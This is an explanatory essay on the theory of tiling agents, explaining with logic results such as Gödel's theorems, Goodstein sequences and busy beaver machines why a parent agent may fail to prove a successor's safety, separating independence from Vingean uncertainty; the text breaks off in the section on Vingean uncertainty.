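# Independence and Vingean uncertainty: two reasons a successor agent's behaviour cannot be verified

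## Background: successor agents, proof, and the claim to be certified

A successor agent is an agent that an earlier agent, called the parent, builds or becomes by rewriting its own code. A parent that cares what happens after the handover needs a reason to expect good behaviour before it switches the successor on, and the strictest kind available is a mathematical proof about the successor's code. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have asked since the early 2010s when a parent can obtain such a proof. They study this question as part of the theory of tiling agents. A design tiles if a parent with that design approves successors built like itself, which approve theirs in turn, like one tile repeated across a floor. *Seeking collaborators*, a project description from this line of research, also describes the subject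 more broadly as the study of when one intelligence can trust another.

A parent can fail to find a proof for two different reasons. The sentence it is trying to prove may be independent of its mathematical theory, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove it, so no search will find a proof. The other possible reason is Vingean uncertainty, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. A parent that builds something more capable than itself does not know exactly what the successor will do, even where it is confident of the outcome. The two can look the same to the parent, because in both cases the search continues without finding a proof.

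Software is ordinarily checked by testing, which may be enough for a single handover. But an agent that modifies itself may do so many times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic flaw that the tests miss, a chain of a thousand rewrites has only about a 37% chance of avoiding such a flaw. Proofs don't become less reliable as the chain grows, provided that the axioms are true and describe the machine correctly.

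### A parent, a successor and two registers

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) sets up the model that most later work starts from. The paper came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In the model, the parent is A1 and the successor is A0. The numbers count down, so A2 would be the agent that built A1.

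Both agents reason in a formal theory T, a fixed stock of axioms and rules of inference, and both obey one rule. An agent performs an action b only after it has found a proof in T that performing b either achieves the goal G or leaves a harmless default, in which nothing of consequence changes. Write Safe(b) for "if the agent performs b, then either G or the default holds". The rule for A0 is then:

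for every action b, if A0 performs b, then T proves Safe(b).

A further condition is that the default holds if A0 performs no action. An agent that never finds a proof therefore does no damage.

The example environment consists of two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, and both start at 0. The goal is for the two numbers to have sum 8 and product 12. Success earns $20, leaving the registers untouched earns $0, and any other outcome costs $1,000. Two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 are the roots of x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which factors into (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0, so the registers must hold 2 and 6, in either order. Once an agent has found this answer, the proof of Safe(b) is short, since it needs only the calculations 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12 and a description of what writing to a register does.

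Under these payoffs, an agent that is right with probability p expects 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars from writing its answer. This exceeds the $0 it would get by leaving the registers alone only when p is above about 98%. The rule A1 and A0 follow is stricter because it requires a proof, and no probability below one is enough.

A1 could solve the puzzle itself, or it could build A0 to solve it. If it builds A0, A1 can inspect A0's code and prove that the write instruction fires only after A0's proof checker has accepted a proof of Safe(b). To conclude that whatever A0 writes is safe, A1 must also infer Safe(b) from "T proves Safe(b)". By Löb's theorem, T does not license this inference in general.

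Nobody in the field treats this model as a description of a working AI system. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in the abstract included in MIRI's *New report*, call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend the model as the best formal account of abstract reasoning available in 2015. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and need no proof before they act. The older model still has an advantage for diagnosing a failed certification, because it gives "the parent has no certificate" an exact meaning, which makes it possible to ask precisely why the certificate is missing.

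### What a formal theory settles

A proof in T is a finite list of formulas that ends in the formula to be proved, where each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference (Cheng 2020, *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*). A machine can check each entry in such a list, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes this decidability as a property of formal systems in general. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the definition doesn't limit a proof's length. If a parent tries every list of up to a million symbols and finds no proof, a longer one may still exist.

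The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms give the rules for adding one, addition and multiplication, and include a principle of induction for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. The two agents' theory T is at least as strong as PA.

A theory of numbers may look like an odd tool for reasoning about computer programs. It works because code, inputs, records of computations and proofs are all finite strings of symbols, and a number can stand for any finite string. The logician Kurt Gödel introduced this coding, and with it "A0 writes 2 and 6" becomes a statement of arithmetic. So does "T proves φ". The construction, which *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) sets out in its modern form, has three layers:

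- Prf(x, y) holds when y is the code of a proof in T of the formula with number x.
- Pr(x), "the formula with number x is provable in T", is the statement that there is a y such that Prf(x, y).
- Con(T), "T is consistent", is the statement that Pr does not hold of the number of the formula 0 ≠ 0.

Checking whether Prf holds for two given numbers takes a finite calculation. Pr adds an unlimited search for y. Con(T) is the claim that one such search never succeeds, so it covers infinitely many numbers.

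A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma-one") has the form "there is a number with property P", where a finite calculation can determine whether any given number has P. The typical example is "this program eventually halts", where the number encodes a complete record of the run. A theory is Σ1-sound, which is a partial form of soundness, if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true.

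Cheng uses the usual definition, in which a sentence is independent of T if T proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, is independent of his other axioms. Independence is relative to a theory. A sentence independent of PA may be easy to prove from stronger axioms, and it becomes trivially provable once someone adds it as an axiom. A sentence that no one has proved yet is not necessarily independent. If T proves a theorem, the theorem is not independent of T, even if its shortest proof would fill every disk on earth and a parent agent could search for it for as long as it runs without finding it.

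Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the most important example: if T is consistent and meets two modest conditions, T does not prove Con(T). The conditions are that a program can recognise T's axioms and that T is stronger than a fragment of PA that restricts induction to Σ1 formulas. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) states them in a version of the theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean 4. Any theory that a mechanical agent of the A1 type could use meets both.

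The theorem establishes only half of independence, since T might still refute Con(T). If T is Σ1-sound, it does not. The negation of Con(T) is the Σ1 sentence "there is a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in T". If T proved that sentence, Σ1-soundness would make it true, and T would then prove every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences. This would contradict Σ1-soundness. Con(T) is therefore independent of T if T is Σ1-sound.

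The same theorem shows that a consistent theory need not be sound. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom gives another consistent theory. Yet this new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt, when in fact the program runs forever. An agent that reasoned in the new theory would hold this false belief without ever contradicting itself. A parent that wants its successor's beliefs about programs to be true must therefore require more than consistency.

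Changing T, even to a stronger theory, does not remove independence. Saitou and Noguchi prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in a form that gives independent sentences for every Σ1-sound theory that has recognisable axioms and extends a system called R0. The axioms of R0 cover little more than the sums, products and inequalities of particular numbers. Robinson arithmetic, a weak relative of PA without induction, cannot even prove that addition is associative, but Cheng reports that every consistent theory that extends it and has a computable list of axioms is incomplete.

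### Four forms the certificate can take

A certificate must be stated as one or more sentences of T before anyone can look for its proof. That means writing A0's code as a number and defining harm as a property of machine states. In the register example, harm is any state other than the untouched one and the two solved ones, if we count writing both registers as a single step. The certificate must also either specify A0's inputs or cover all possible inputs. T doesn't determine what an unread sensor will show, so T can't settle a sentence that depends on the reading, and a parent could mistake this trivial kind of independence for the serious kind.

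How the parent words its claim largely decides whether a proof is guaranteed to exist.

| Form | What the certificate claims | Logical shape | Does T prove it when it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run | This run ends in action b | There is a finite record of the run, and it ends in b | Always |
| Bounded | No run of up to n steps does harm | A check of finitely many cases | Always |
| Unbounded | No run of any length does harm | For every n, the check up to n succeeds | Sometimes |
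| Soundness | Whatever the successor proves is true | For every formula φ, if T proves φ, then φ | Never in full, if the successor reasons in T |

In the single-run claim, A0's inputs are fixed. A run that ends leaves a record of the machine's state at the start and after each step. Each state is a particular number and follows from the one before by a fixed rule, so T can confirm each transition by calculation. Together, these confirmations form a proof. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) records the general fact that a Σ1 sentence is true exactly when Robinson arithmetic proves it. The strength of T hardly matters here, but the amount of computation does, because a proof of this kind gets longer as the run does.

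If a single-run claim is false because the run ends in some other action, T refutes it by the same sort of calculation. The claim is also false if the run never ends, but to refute it then, T would have to prove that the run never ends, which it may be unable to do.

T can settle any bounded claim, meaning one about a program's first n steps for a definite number n. A program can read only a limited amount of input in n steps, so it has finitely many possible runs. If the claim is true, T can prove it by working through them all, and if it is false, some particular run refutes it. The number of runs can grow quickly with n. A successor that takes one yes-or-no reading per step has 2ⁿ possible input histories, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred steps, which is too many for any parent to check one at a time. The parent may find a shorter proof that treats many cases together, but the argument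 guarantees only that some proof exists, not that a short one does.

The guarantee does not hold for the unbounded claim, although many claims of this form are still easy to prove. For example, if A0's code contains no write instruction, a one-line proof by induction shows that the registers hold 0 forever. They hold 0 at the start, and if they hold 0 after x steps, they also hold 0 after x + 1 steps.

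A different successor gives a claim that T can neither prove nor refute. It runs through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and checks whether each one is the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in T. If it ever finds such a number, it writes 1 into both registers and costs its parent $1,000. Otherwise it moves on to the next. If T is consistent, this successor never does harm, and for each particular n, T can prove that it does no harm within n steps by following the run that far. But T can also prove, by reasoning about the code, that the successor does harm exactly if T is inconsistent. A proof in T that it never does harm would therefore yield a proof in T of Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. If T is Σ1-sound, it cannot refute the claim either, so the claim is independent of T.

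If the successor in the example were harmful, some finite run would show the harm, and tracing that run in T would refute the certificate. An unbounded claim of this kind is therefore true if it is independent of T, and a parent that insists on proof rejects a safe successor in such a case.

T cannot state "whatever T proves is true" as a single sentence, because it has no formula that expresses truth for every sentence of its own language. Soundness is instead stated as a schema, with one sentence for each formula φ: if T proves φ, then φ. Many of these sentences are easy to prove, because whenever T proves φ, it also proves the weaker statement "if T proves φ, then φ". But when φ is 0 ≠ 0, the sentence is "if T proves 0 ≠ 0, then 0 ≠ 0". Since T refutes 0 ≠ 0, this sentence is equivalent to Con(T), so a consistent T cannot prove it.

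The problem extends beyond such exotic cases to much of what a parent cares about. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, prove that no Σ1-sound theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list proves its own Σ1-soundness, even if the theory is too weak to contain Robinson arithmetic. "This run ends in action b" is a Σ1 sentence, so T proves every true claim of that form but does not prove the general statement that such claims are true whenever T proves them. Chao and Seraji also generalize the result to theories extending PA whose axioms are too complicated for any program to list, with a correspondingly stronger kind of soundness in place of Σ1-soundness. An agent could not use such a theory, but the result suggests that the limit does not come from the list of axioms being too simple.

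A1 needs to know that every action A0 ever performs is safe, which is an unbounded claim. The obvious way to prove this certificate is through the soundness schema. A0 acts only on proofs and what T proves is true, so A0's actions are safe. If that approach fails, another may work. Suppose that A0, instead of searching for proofs, tries pairs of numbers and writes a pair only after checking that its sum is 8 and its product is 12. A1 can then prove the certificate directly from A0's code, without appealing to the soundness of anything. The certificate is not independent just because one way of proving it relies on an independent sentence, so a parent that gets stuck should first establish which of the two it has been trying to prove.

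### The Vingean principle and the missing certificate

T proves every true single-run claim, so a parent could try to rely on those claims alone. It would have to work out what A0 will do, which generally means doing A0's reasoning itself, and then prove that this action is safe.

The Vingean principle requires a parent to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions, because a parent that could predict them in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent's reasoning must therefore refer to those actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action that A0 performs is safe".

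Fallenstein and Soares give the reason in the abstract that MIRI published. The rule about quantifiers appears in *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment. The entry adds that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in the same position with respect to its moves. Arbital also extends the idea to an agent deciding whether to think for another minute. The agent must expect its further thoughts to serve its goal, even though it cannot know what they will be.

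The principle hardly restricts A1 in the register example, because A1 needs to know only that A0 will write either 2 and 6 or 6 and 2, not which. As a general policy, though, it excludes single-run certificates, because they name the action. It also counts against a bounded certificate that the parent obtains by simulating every run. That certificate is worded generally, as it should be, but the parent has to compute everything the successor would have computed to obtain it. General claims proved by general reasoning about the code remain attractive, and these include the unbounded and soundness claims, which T is not guaranteed to prove.

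Suppose A1 has failed to find a certificate for a successor. If the successor is the one that searches for contradictions in T, no proof exists, so a faster computer would not help. If the claim is a bounded one with 10³⁰ cases and is true, a proof exists but A1 has not reached it. This is the computation gap, the part of Vingean uncertainty that more computing steps would remove. The information gap is the part that comes from facts the successor will observe and the parent has not. For example, suppose A0 will read the required sum and product from a display that lights up only after A1 has handed over. If the display shows 9 and 20, A0 will write 4 and 5, but A1 cannot predict this by computing more, because it has not seen the display. A1 may still be able to prove that A0's numbers will match whatever sum and product the display shows.

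All three parents report that they searched for a proof and found none. Stronger axioms could help the parent that faces the contradiction hunter, but they would not light up the display. More computing time helps with the 10³⁰ cases, at least in principle, but not with an independent claim. So before a parent without a certificate tries to repair anything, it has to ask whether there is no proof to find or whether it has too little computation or information to find one.

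## Testing whether the claim is independent

A parent needs an argument about T to show that its claim is independent, because searching longer cannot show this. The following test supplies that argument in three steps, starting with the step that takes the least work.

1. Check whether a finite run settles the claim. If the claim concerns a single finished run or a fixed number of steps, T can settle it by calculation, so it is not independent. If the claim covers runs of every length, run the successor for as long as is practical. If it does harm, T refutes the claim. If it takes no input and returns to an exact earlier state, memory included, it will repeat the same cycle forever, and T can prove that too.
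2. Assume the claim and try to derive Con(T) from it, using only the axioms of T. If this works, a consistent T cannot prove the claim.
3. Prove the claim in a stronger theory that there is good reason to consider sound. The claim is then true, and a sound T does not refute true claims.

A claim is independent of a sound T if both the derivation of Con(T) and the proof in the stronger theory succeed.

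If Con(T) can be derived from the claim using only T's axioms, then a consistent T cannot prove the claim. If it did, it would also prove Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The restriction to T's axioms is necessary. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory (Zermelo–Fraenkel with the axiom of choice), proves that 2 + 2 = 4 implies Con(PA), simply because ZFC proves Con(PA). This doesn't make 2 + 2 = 4 unprovable in PA, which proves it in a few lines.

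The parent learns very little from a failed attempt to derive Con(T). Some independent sentences are too weak to imply Con(T), and the logician J. Barkley Rosser constructed an example in 1936. Many other claims are open. Suppose a successor does harm if it ever finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The successor could run for years without incident, but nobody has derived Con(PA) from the conjecture or proved the conjecture in a stronger theory. The test is therefore inconclusive, and the parent should record the claim as unsettled, not as independent.

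### Unprovable is only half of independent

If Con(T) follows from the claim, then T doesn't prove the claim. T may still refute it, so showing independence also requires ruling out a refutation.

The earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", shows how this can happen. Let U be this theory, and suppose we apply the test to the claim "U is consistent". The claim is Con(U) itself, so Con(U) follows from it immediately, and U therefore does not prove the claim.

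Yet the claim is not independent of U. Every axiom of PA is also an axiom of U, so a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in U. One of U's axioms asserts that PA has a contradiction, so U proves that U has one too, even though U is consistent.

ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and hence that U is consistent, so the claim also has a proof in a stronger theory. But we cannot infer from the claim's truth that U does not refute it, because that inference requires U to be sound. A parent therefore has to ask what grounds it has for trusting both its own T and the stronger theory.

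### A successor that searches for contradictions

We can now apply the whole test to the successor that checks one number after another for the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in T. Suppose it tracks its place with a counter and, if it ever finds such a code, pulls a lever that does serious harm and then stops. The parent wants to prove that this successor never pulls the lever.

Vingean uncertainty plays no part in this case. The successor takes no input, so it will never learn a fact that the parent lacks. Each check is a routine calculation, and a parent with a slightly faster computer could run a copy and know each step in advance. The successor makes no plans and never improves its methods. Even so, the parent cannot obtain the certificate.

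Finite runs don't settle the question. If T is consistent, no run shows harm, and the successor never returns to an earlier state because its counter only grows.

T can derive Con(T) from the assumption that the successor never pulls the lever. Suppose T has a proof of 0 ≠ 0, with code k. Every check ends, so the counter eventually reaches k, where the check succeeds and the successor pulls the lever. This contradicts the assumption, so T has no proof of 0 ≠ 0. The argument needs only the successor's code and ordinary induction, both of which are available in T. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that the successor never pulls the lever.

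Let T be PA. In the stronger theory ZFC, we can construct the set of natural numbers and show that every axiom of PA is true of it. Everything PA proves is then true of it too. Since 0 ≠ 0 is false, PA cannot prove it, so we have a proof in ZFC that the successor never pulls the lever. Anyone who accepts ZFC can be certain that the successor is safe, while a parent that reasons in PA can search forever without finding a proof. If T is ZFC, the proof of safety needs axioms beyond those of ZFC.

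The obvious proof, by induction on the counter, fails at the inductive step. The base case holds, since 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 0. The parent must then show, for a general n, that if no number up to n is such a code, n + 1 isn't one either. It can check n + 1 for any particular n, but the fact that no earlier number is such a code gives no general reason why n + 1 isn't one. A cleverer induction would not help, because the derivation of Con(T) rules out every proof in T.

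The remaining half, that T doesn't prove the successor *will* pull the lever, requires a condition stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) gives the argument for a machine of this type in an appendix, using a condition called ω-consistency. A theory violates this condition if it proves "some number has property P" but also proves that 0 lacks P, that 1 lacks P, and so on for every number. If T proved "the successor pulls the lever at some step", it would violate ω-consistency, because T also proves, for each particular step, that the successor doesn't pull the lever then. The theory U does violate it. A parent reasoning in U about the successor that searches U's proofs could prove that a harmless machine is dangerous.

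### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

The successor above takes only a paragraph to describe, but a complete program for it might be enormous. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, wrote out a program whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. Their program is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a finite table of states controls how the machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It has 7,910 states and two symbols, and it starts on a blank tape.

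Yedidia and Aaronson's machine looks for a counterexample to a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman about graphs whose nodes are finite sets of rational numbers. They didn't have it search through ZFC's proofs directly because they expected that to take far more states. Friedman's statement is equivalent to the consistency of a theory called SRP, which is ZFC plus some additional axioms. A ZFC proof that the machine runs forever would therefore yield a ZFC proof that SRP, and hence ZFC, is consistent.

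The distinction between unprovable and independent matters here too. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Yedidia and Aaronson also conclude that ZFC cannot prove that the machine halts, but for this they assume that SRP is consistent. In that case the machine does run forever, and ZFC does not prove otherwise as long as it proves no false claims about halting, a condition they leave unstated. They are less careful in their introduction, where they go directly from "ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever" to "independent". In *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, Aaronson later described the result as assuming the consistency of a stronger system.

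Much smaller machines followed. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists machines by Stefan O'Rear with 1,919 and then 748 states, both from the same month as the original, followed by machines with 745 states by Johannes Riebel in 2023, 636 by Rohan Ridenour in 2024 and 432 by Andrew J. Wade in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026 the record fell four more times, partly with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, reaching 215 states with a machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov. The wiki links to a formal verification of this machine in the proof assistant Rocq, whereas the 7,910-state machine relies on a result for which Friedman has published no proof.

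The upper bound of 215 states comes from the more direct approach. The machine lists proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Leaving out the axiom of choice makes no difference, because ZF and ZFC prove the same claims about which Turing machines run forever. With two symbols, the machine's table has only 430 entries. A parent that reasons in PA also cannot prove that the machine runs forever, since PA is weaker than ZF. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 372-state machine specifically for PA.

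These machines also show why no general waiting time can be long enough for the check on finite runs. The busy beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with k states can take before halting when started on a blank tape. A parent that knew BB(k) could determine whether each such machine halts by running it for BB(k) steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will.

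BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2016, Yedidia and Aaronson could give this number only as a lower bound, but it has since been proved in Rocq to be the exact value. If ZFC is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(k) for any k of 215 states or more. A proof of the value of BB(215), together with a record of the 215-state machine's first BB(215) steps, would prove that the machine runs forever, and so that ZF is consistent. The threshold may be much lower. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20 states for ZF and at most 10 for PA.

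Keeping a machine small therefore does little to prevent independence. But people designed every machine in this list to have unprovable behaviour, so the list doesn't show how often the problem would affect a successor built to do useful work.

### Every instance provable, but not the universal claim

A claim can be independent even without the self-reference of a successor that searches T's own proofs. Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944, involve only whole numbers, yet PA cannot prove that they all reach zero.

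To build one, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Then we replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. If we start from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we start from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. This is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, so the number after it is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1 = 41, and then come 60 and 83.

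Despite appearances, every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. If the sequence starts at 4, the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's proof uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. He replaced the current base in each term with the infinite ordinal ω. Changing the base, for example from 3 to 4, then leaves the ordinal the same, but subtracting 1 always lowers it. Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, every Goodstein sequence must reach 0.

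Suppose a successor works through the starting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It opens a valve before it computes each sequence and closes the valve when the sequence reaches 0. The parent wants to prove that the valve always closes. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, because a finite calculation reaches 0, though the calculation may be too long to write out. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove it for all starting numbers at once.

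The test explains why Goodstein's theorem is independent of PA. PA can derive Con(PA) from the theorem, so PA cannot prove the theorem if PA is consistent. Goodstein's argument proves the theorem in ZFC, so PA cannot refute it if PA is sound. Unlike "the successor never pulls the lever", the theorem concerns something that must eventually happen every time, but claims of either form can be independent.

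PA proves each instance, and it also proves the general statement "for every starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0". A parent with this statement is in the same situation as the machine that Weaver (2013) examines in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. That machine may act only once it has proved a condition of the form "for every n, A(n)", and it has already proved "for every n, T proves A(n)". Löb's theorem blocks the general step from "T proves A(n)" to A(n), so the machine has no obvious way to prove the condition.

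The instances of a universal claim can all happen to be true for no common reason, and this is not puzzling. Weaver's example is a claim such as "the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s", which one can check for each n without ever finding a reason that covers them all. It is strange, however, that the machine can have a single general proof that all the instances are provable and still be unable to prove the universal claim.

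Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a suitable choice of theory would avoid this. The theory would have to be reflectively coherent, meaning that whenever it proves "for every n, T proves A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory that contains PA and has axioms a program can list is reflectively coherent. The argument is short. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in T", and reason inside T about an arbitrary n:

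- If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so T proves A(n).
- If n is the code of such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(n).

Either way, T proves A(n). So T proves "for every n, T proves A(n)". If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove "for every n, A(n)", which is Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

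Here A(n) asserts that the contradiction-searching successor leaves its lever alone when the counter is at n. The parent can therefore prove that each step has a safety proof, but it cannot prove that every step is safe. Weaver points out that this is more than a problem of feasibility, because the machine may be unable to establish the universal condition no matter how much work it does.

A proof that every instance is provable is still useful for the test if a finite calculation can check each instance. Suppose T proves "for every n, T proves A(n)", and we add Con(T) as an axiom. If A(n) were false for some n, T would prove its negation by calculation. T would then prove both A(n) and its negation, which contradicts Con(T). So T together with Con(T) proves "for every n, A(n)". This theory is stronger than T, but anyone who thinks T is sound has good reason to accept it too. To establish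 independence, the parent then only needs to derive Con(T) from the claim.

### Undecidability and independence

Some papers about AI safety report that a question about programs is undecidable. Logicians occasionally use this word to mean independent, but in computability theory a family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. Independence is a relation between one sentence and one theory. A yes-or-no question about a single successor is never undecidable in the computability sense, because either the program that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

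Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove an undecidability result about self-modification. They represent agents as programs and give a program p the score J(p) = 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A certifier is a program V that takes p and q as input and always halts, either accepting or rejecting the change. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. They prove that no certifier is both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

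To prove it, suppose that V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that, on input 0, runs V on the pair p and q, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. To do this, q needs access to its own code, which is possible by Kleene's recursion theorem. By that theorem, for any computable method f of turning one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Here f turns e into a program that runs V on p and e and then outputs the value that makes V's verdict wrong.

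Since V always halts, q halts too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, so V is not sound, because it has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, so V is not complete, because it has rejected an improvement. Both cases contradict the assumption.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which says that no program decides a nontrivial property of what programs compute. They also show that a certifier with access to random numbers and an error rate of at most one third does no better, and neither does a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one.

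None of this makes the claim "q improves on p" independent of T. For any actual certifier V, both p and q halt on input 0, so their runs give a proof or a refutation of the claim in T. V gives the wrong answer about q, but T proves the right one. A different certifier would be wrong about a different q, and T could prove the right answer in that case too.

A family of claims can also be decidable even though each claim in it is independent of T. We can make infinitely many versions of the contradiction-searching successor by adding one, two, three or more instructions that do nothing. If T is consistent, no version ever pulls its lever, so a program that always prints "safe" is correct about all of them. Yet if T is Σ1-sound, the claim that a given version never pulls its lever is independent of T.

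Undecidability does imply that some instances are independent. Suppose T is sound and settles every claim of the form "q improves on p". A program could then list the proofs of T until it found a proof of the claim or its negation, and accept or reject q accordingly. It would always halt with the right answer, which Theorem 1 rules out. So at least one such claim is independent of T. In fact, infinitely many are, because a program could store the answers to any finite number of exceptions in a table.

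Moser and colleagues use a related argument to show that any certifier that relies on checking proofs in a fixed sound system misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list all the pairs such a certifier accepts, but no program can list all the pairs that are real improvements, since J(p) may be 0 because p runs forever. Neither argument gives an example of a missed improvement, but we can construct one. Let p search T's proofs and output 1 if it finds a contradiction, and let q output 1 immediately. Then q improves on p exactly if T is consistent, so if T is sound, the claim that q improves on p is independent of T.

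A parent cannot explain its failed search by citing Theorem 1 or Rice's theorem, because its own successor may be one of the many that T can settle. It has to run the test on that particular successor.

Moser and colleagues also identify a setting in which the guarantees hold again. Each candidate runs for at most a fixed number of steps and succeeds only if it outputs 1 within that limit. The number of proposals and the time for producing each one are also limited. A program can then run every candidate and choose one with a higher bounded score than the current agent, if one exists. The self-referential q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the entire selection procedure, which takes more steps than q is allowed. Similarly, for certificates, T settles any claim about a fixed number of steps.

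These guarantees concern only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true score. With ten tasks, for example, the first agent solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. Each update makes one slow task fast and gives up another slow task. After five updates both scores are 5, and a selection procedure that uses only the bounded score has approved every update. The failure occurs because the parent certified a claim about the bounded score instead of the true score. Independence does not cause it, since all the agents halt on every task and T can prove their true scores.

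*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents undecidability (Rice's theorem) and independence (Gödel's first incompleteness theorem) as separate results, but treats both as reasons why nobody can verify a sufficiently general AI system. It defines its main term, "unverifiability", to cover undecidable problems and those that programs can solve only with an impractical amount of computation. The definition does not cover independence separately, and the paper identifies no particular safety claim that is independent.

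This leads to an error about self-modifying systems. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no program can determine for every system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. From this, Gumbau Mezquita infers that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, but there is a simple counterexample.

Let "safe" mean that an agent answers every input. The rewrite rule depends on the agent's answer to input 0. If that answer is even, the next generation adds 2 to all the agent's answers. If it is odd, the next generation answers input 0 and hangs on everything else. The rule meets the conditions of the theorem. It turns the agent that always answers 1 into an unsafe one, and it leaves an agent that never answers anything unresponsive. If we start with the agent that always answers 0, its descendants always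 answer 2, then 4, then 6, so their behaviour never stops changing, and PA proves by a one-line induction that every one of them is safe.

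## Testing whether the parent lacks computation or information

When a parent cannot show that its claim is independent of T, the claim may have a proof or refutation that the parent cannot find. The parent may lack the computing steps, or it may lack a fact that the successor will observe later. Both are cases of Vingean uncertainty.

### From an unwritten story to Deep Blue

Vinge never wrote the sequel to his early story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes a passage in which Vinge describes this as a problem for every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than human. An author can fake quickness by spending a month on a reply the character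 gives in a second, but faking an idea the author would never have had is much harder.

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first publication on the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes our existing models of the future useless. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

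In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes himself as a very weak chess player who cannot predict the former world champion Garry Kasparov's next move but can predict that Kasparov will win. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. The more capable we think an agent is, the less sure we are of its exact actions and the more sure we are of their outcome.

The standard argument for the first half of this uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. It has four steps:

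1. Suppose you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. You could then play at least as well as Deep Blue, by always making the move you predict.
3. You cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So there are positions in which you cannot predict its move.

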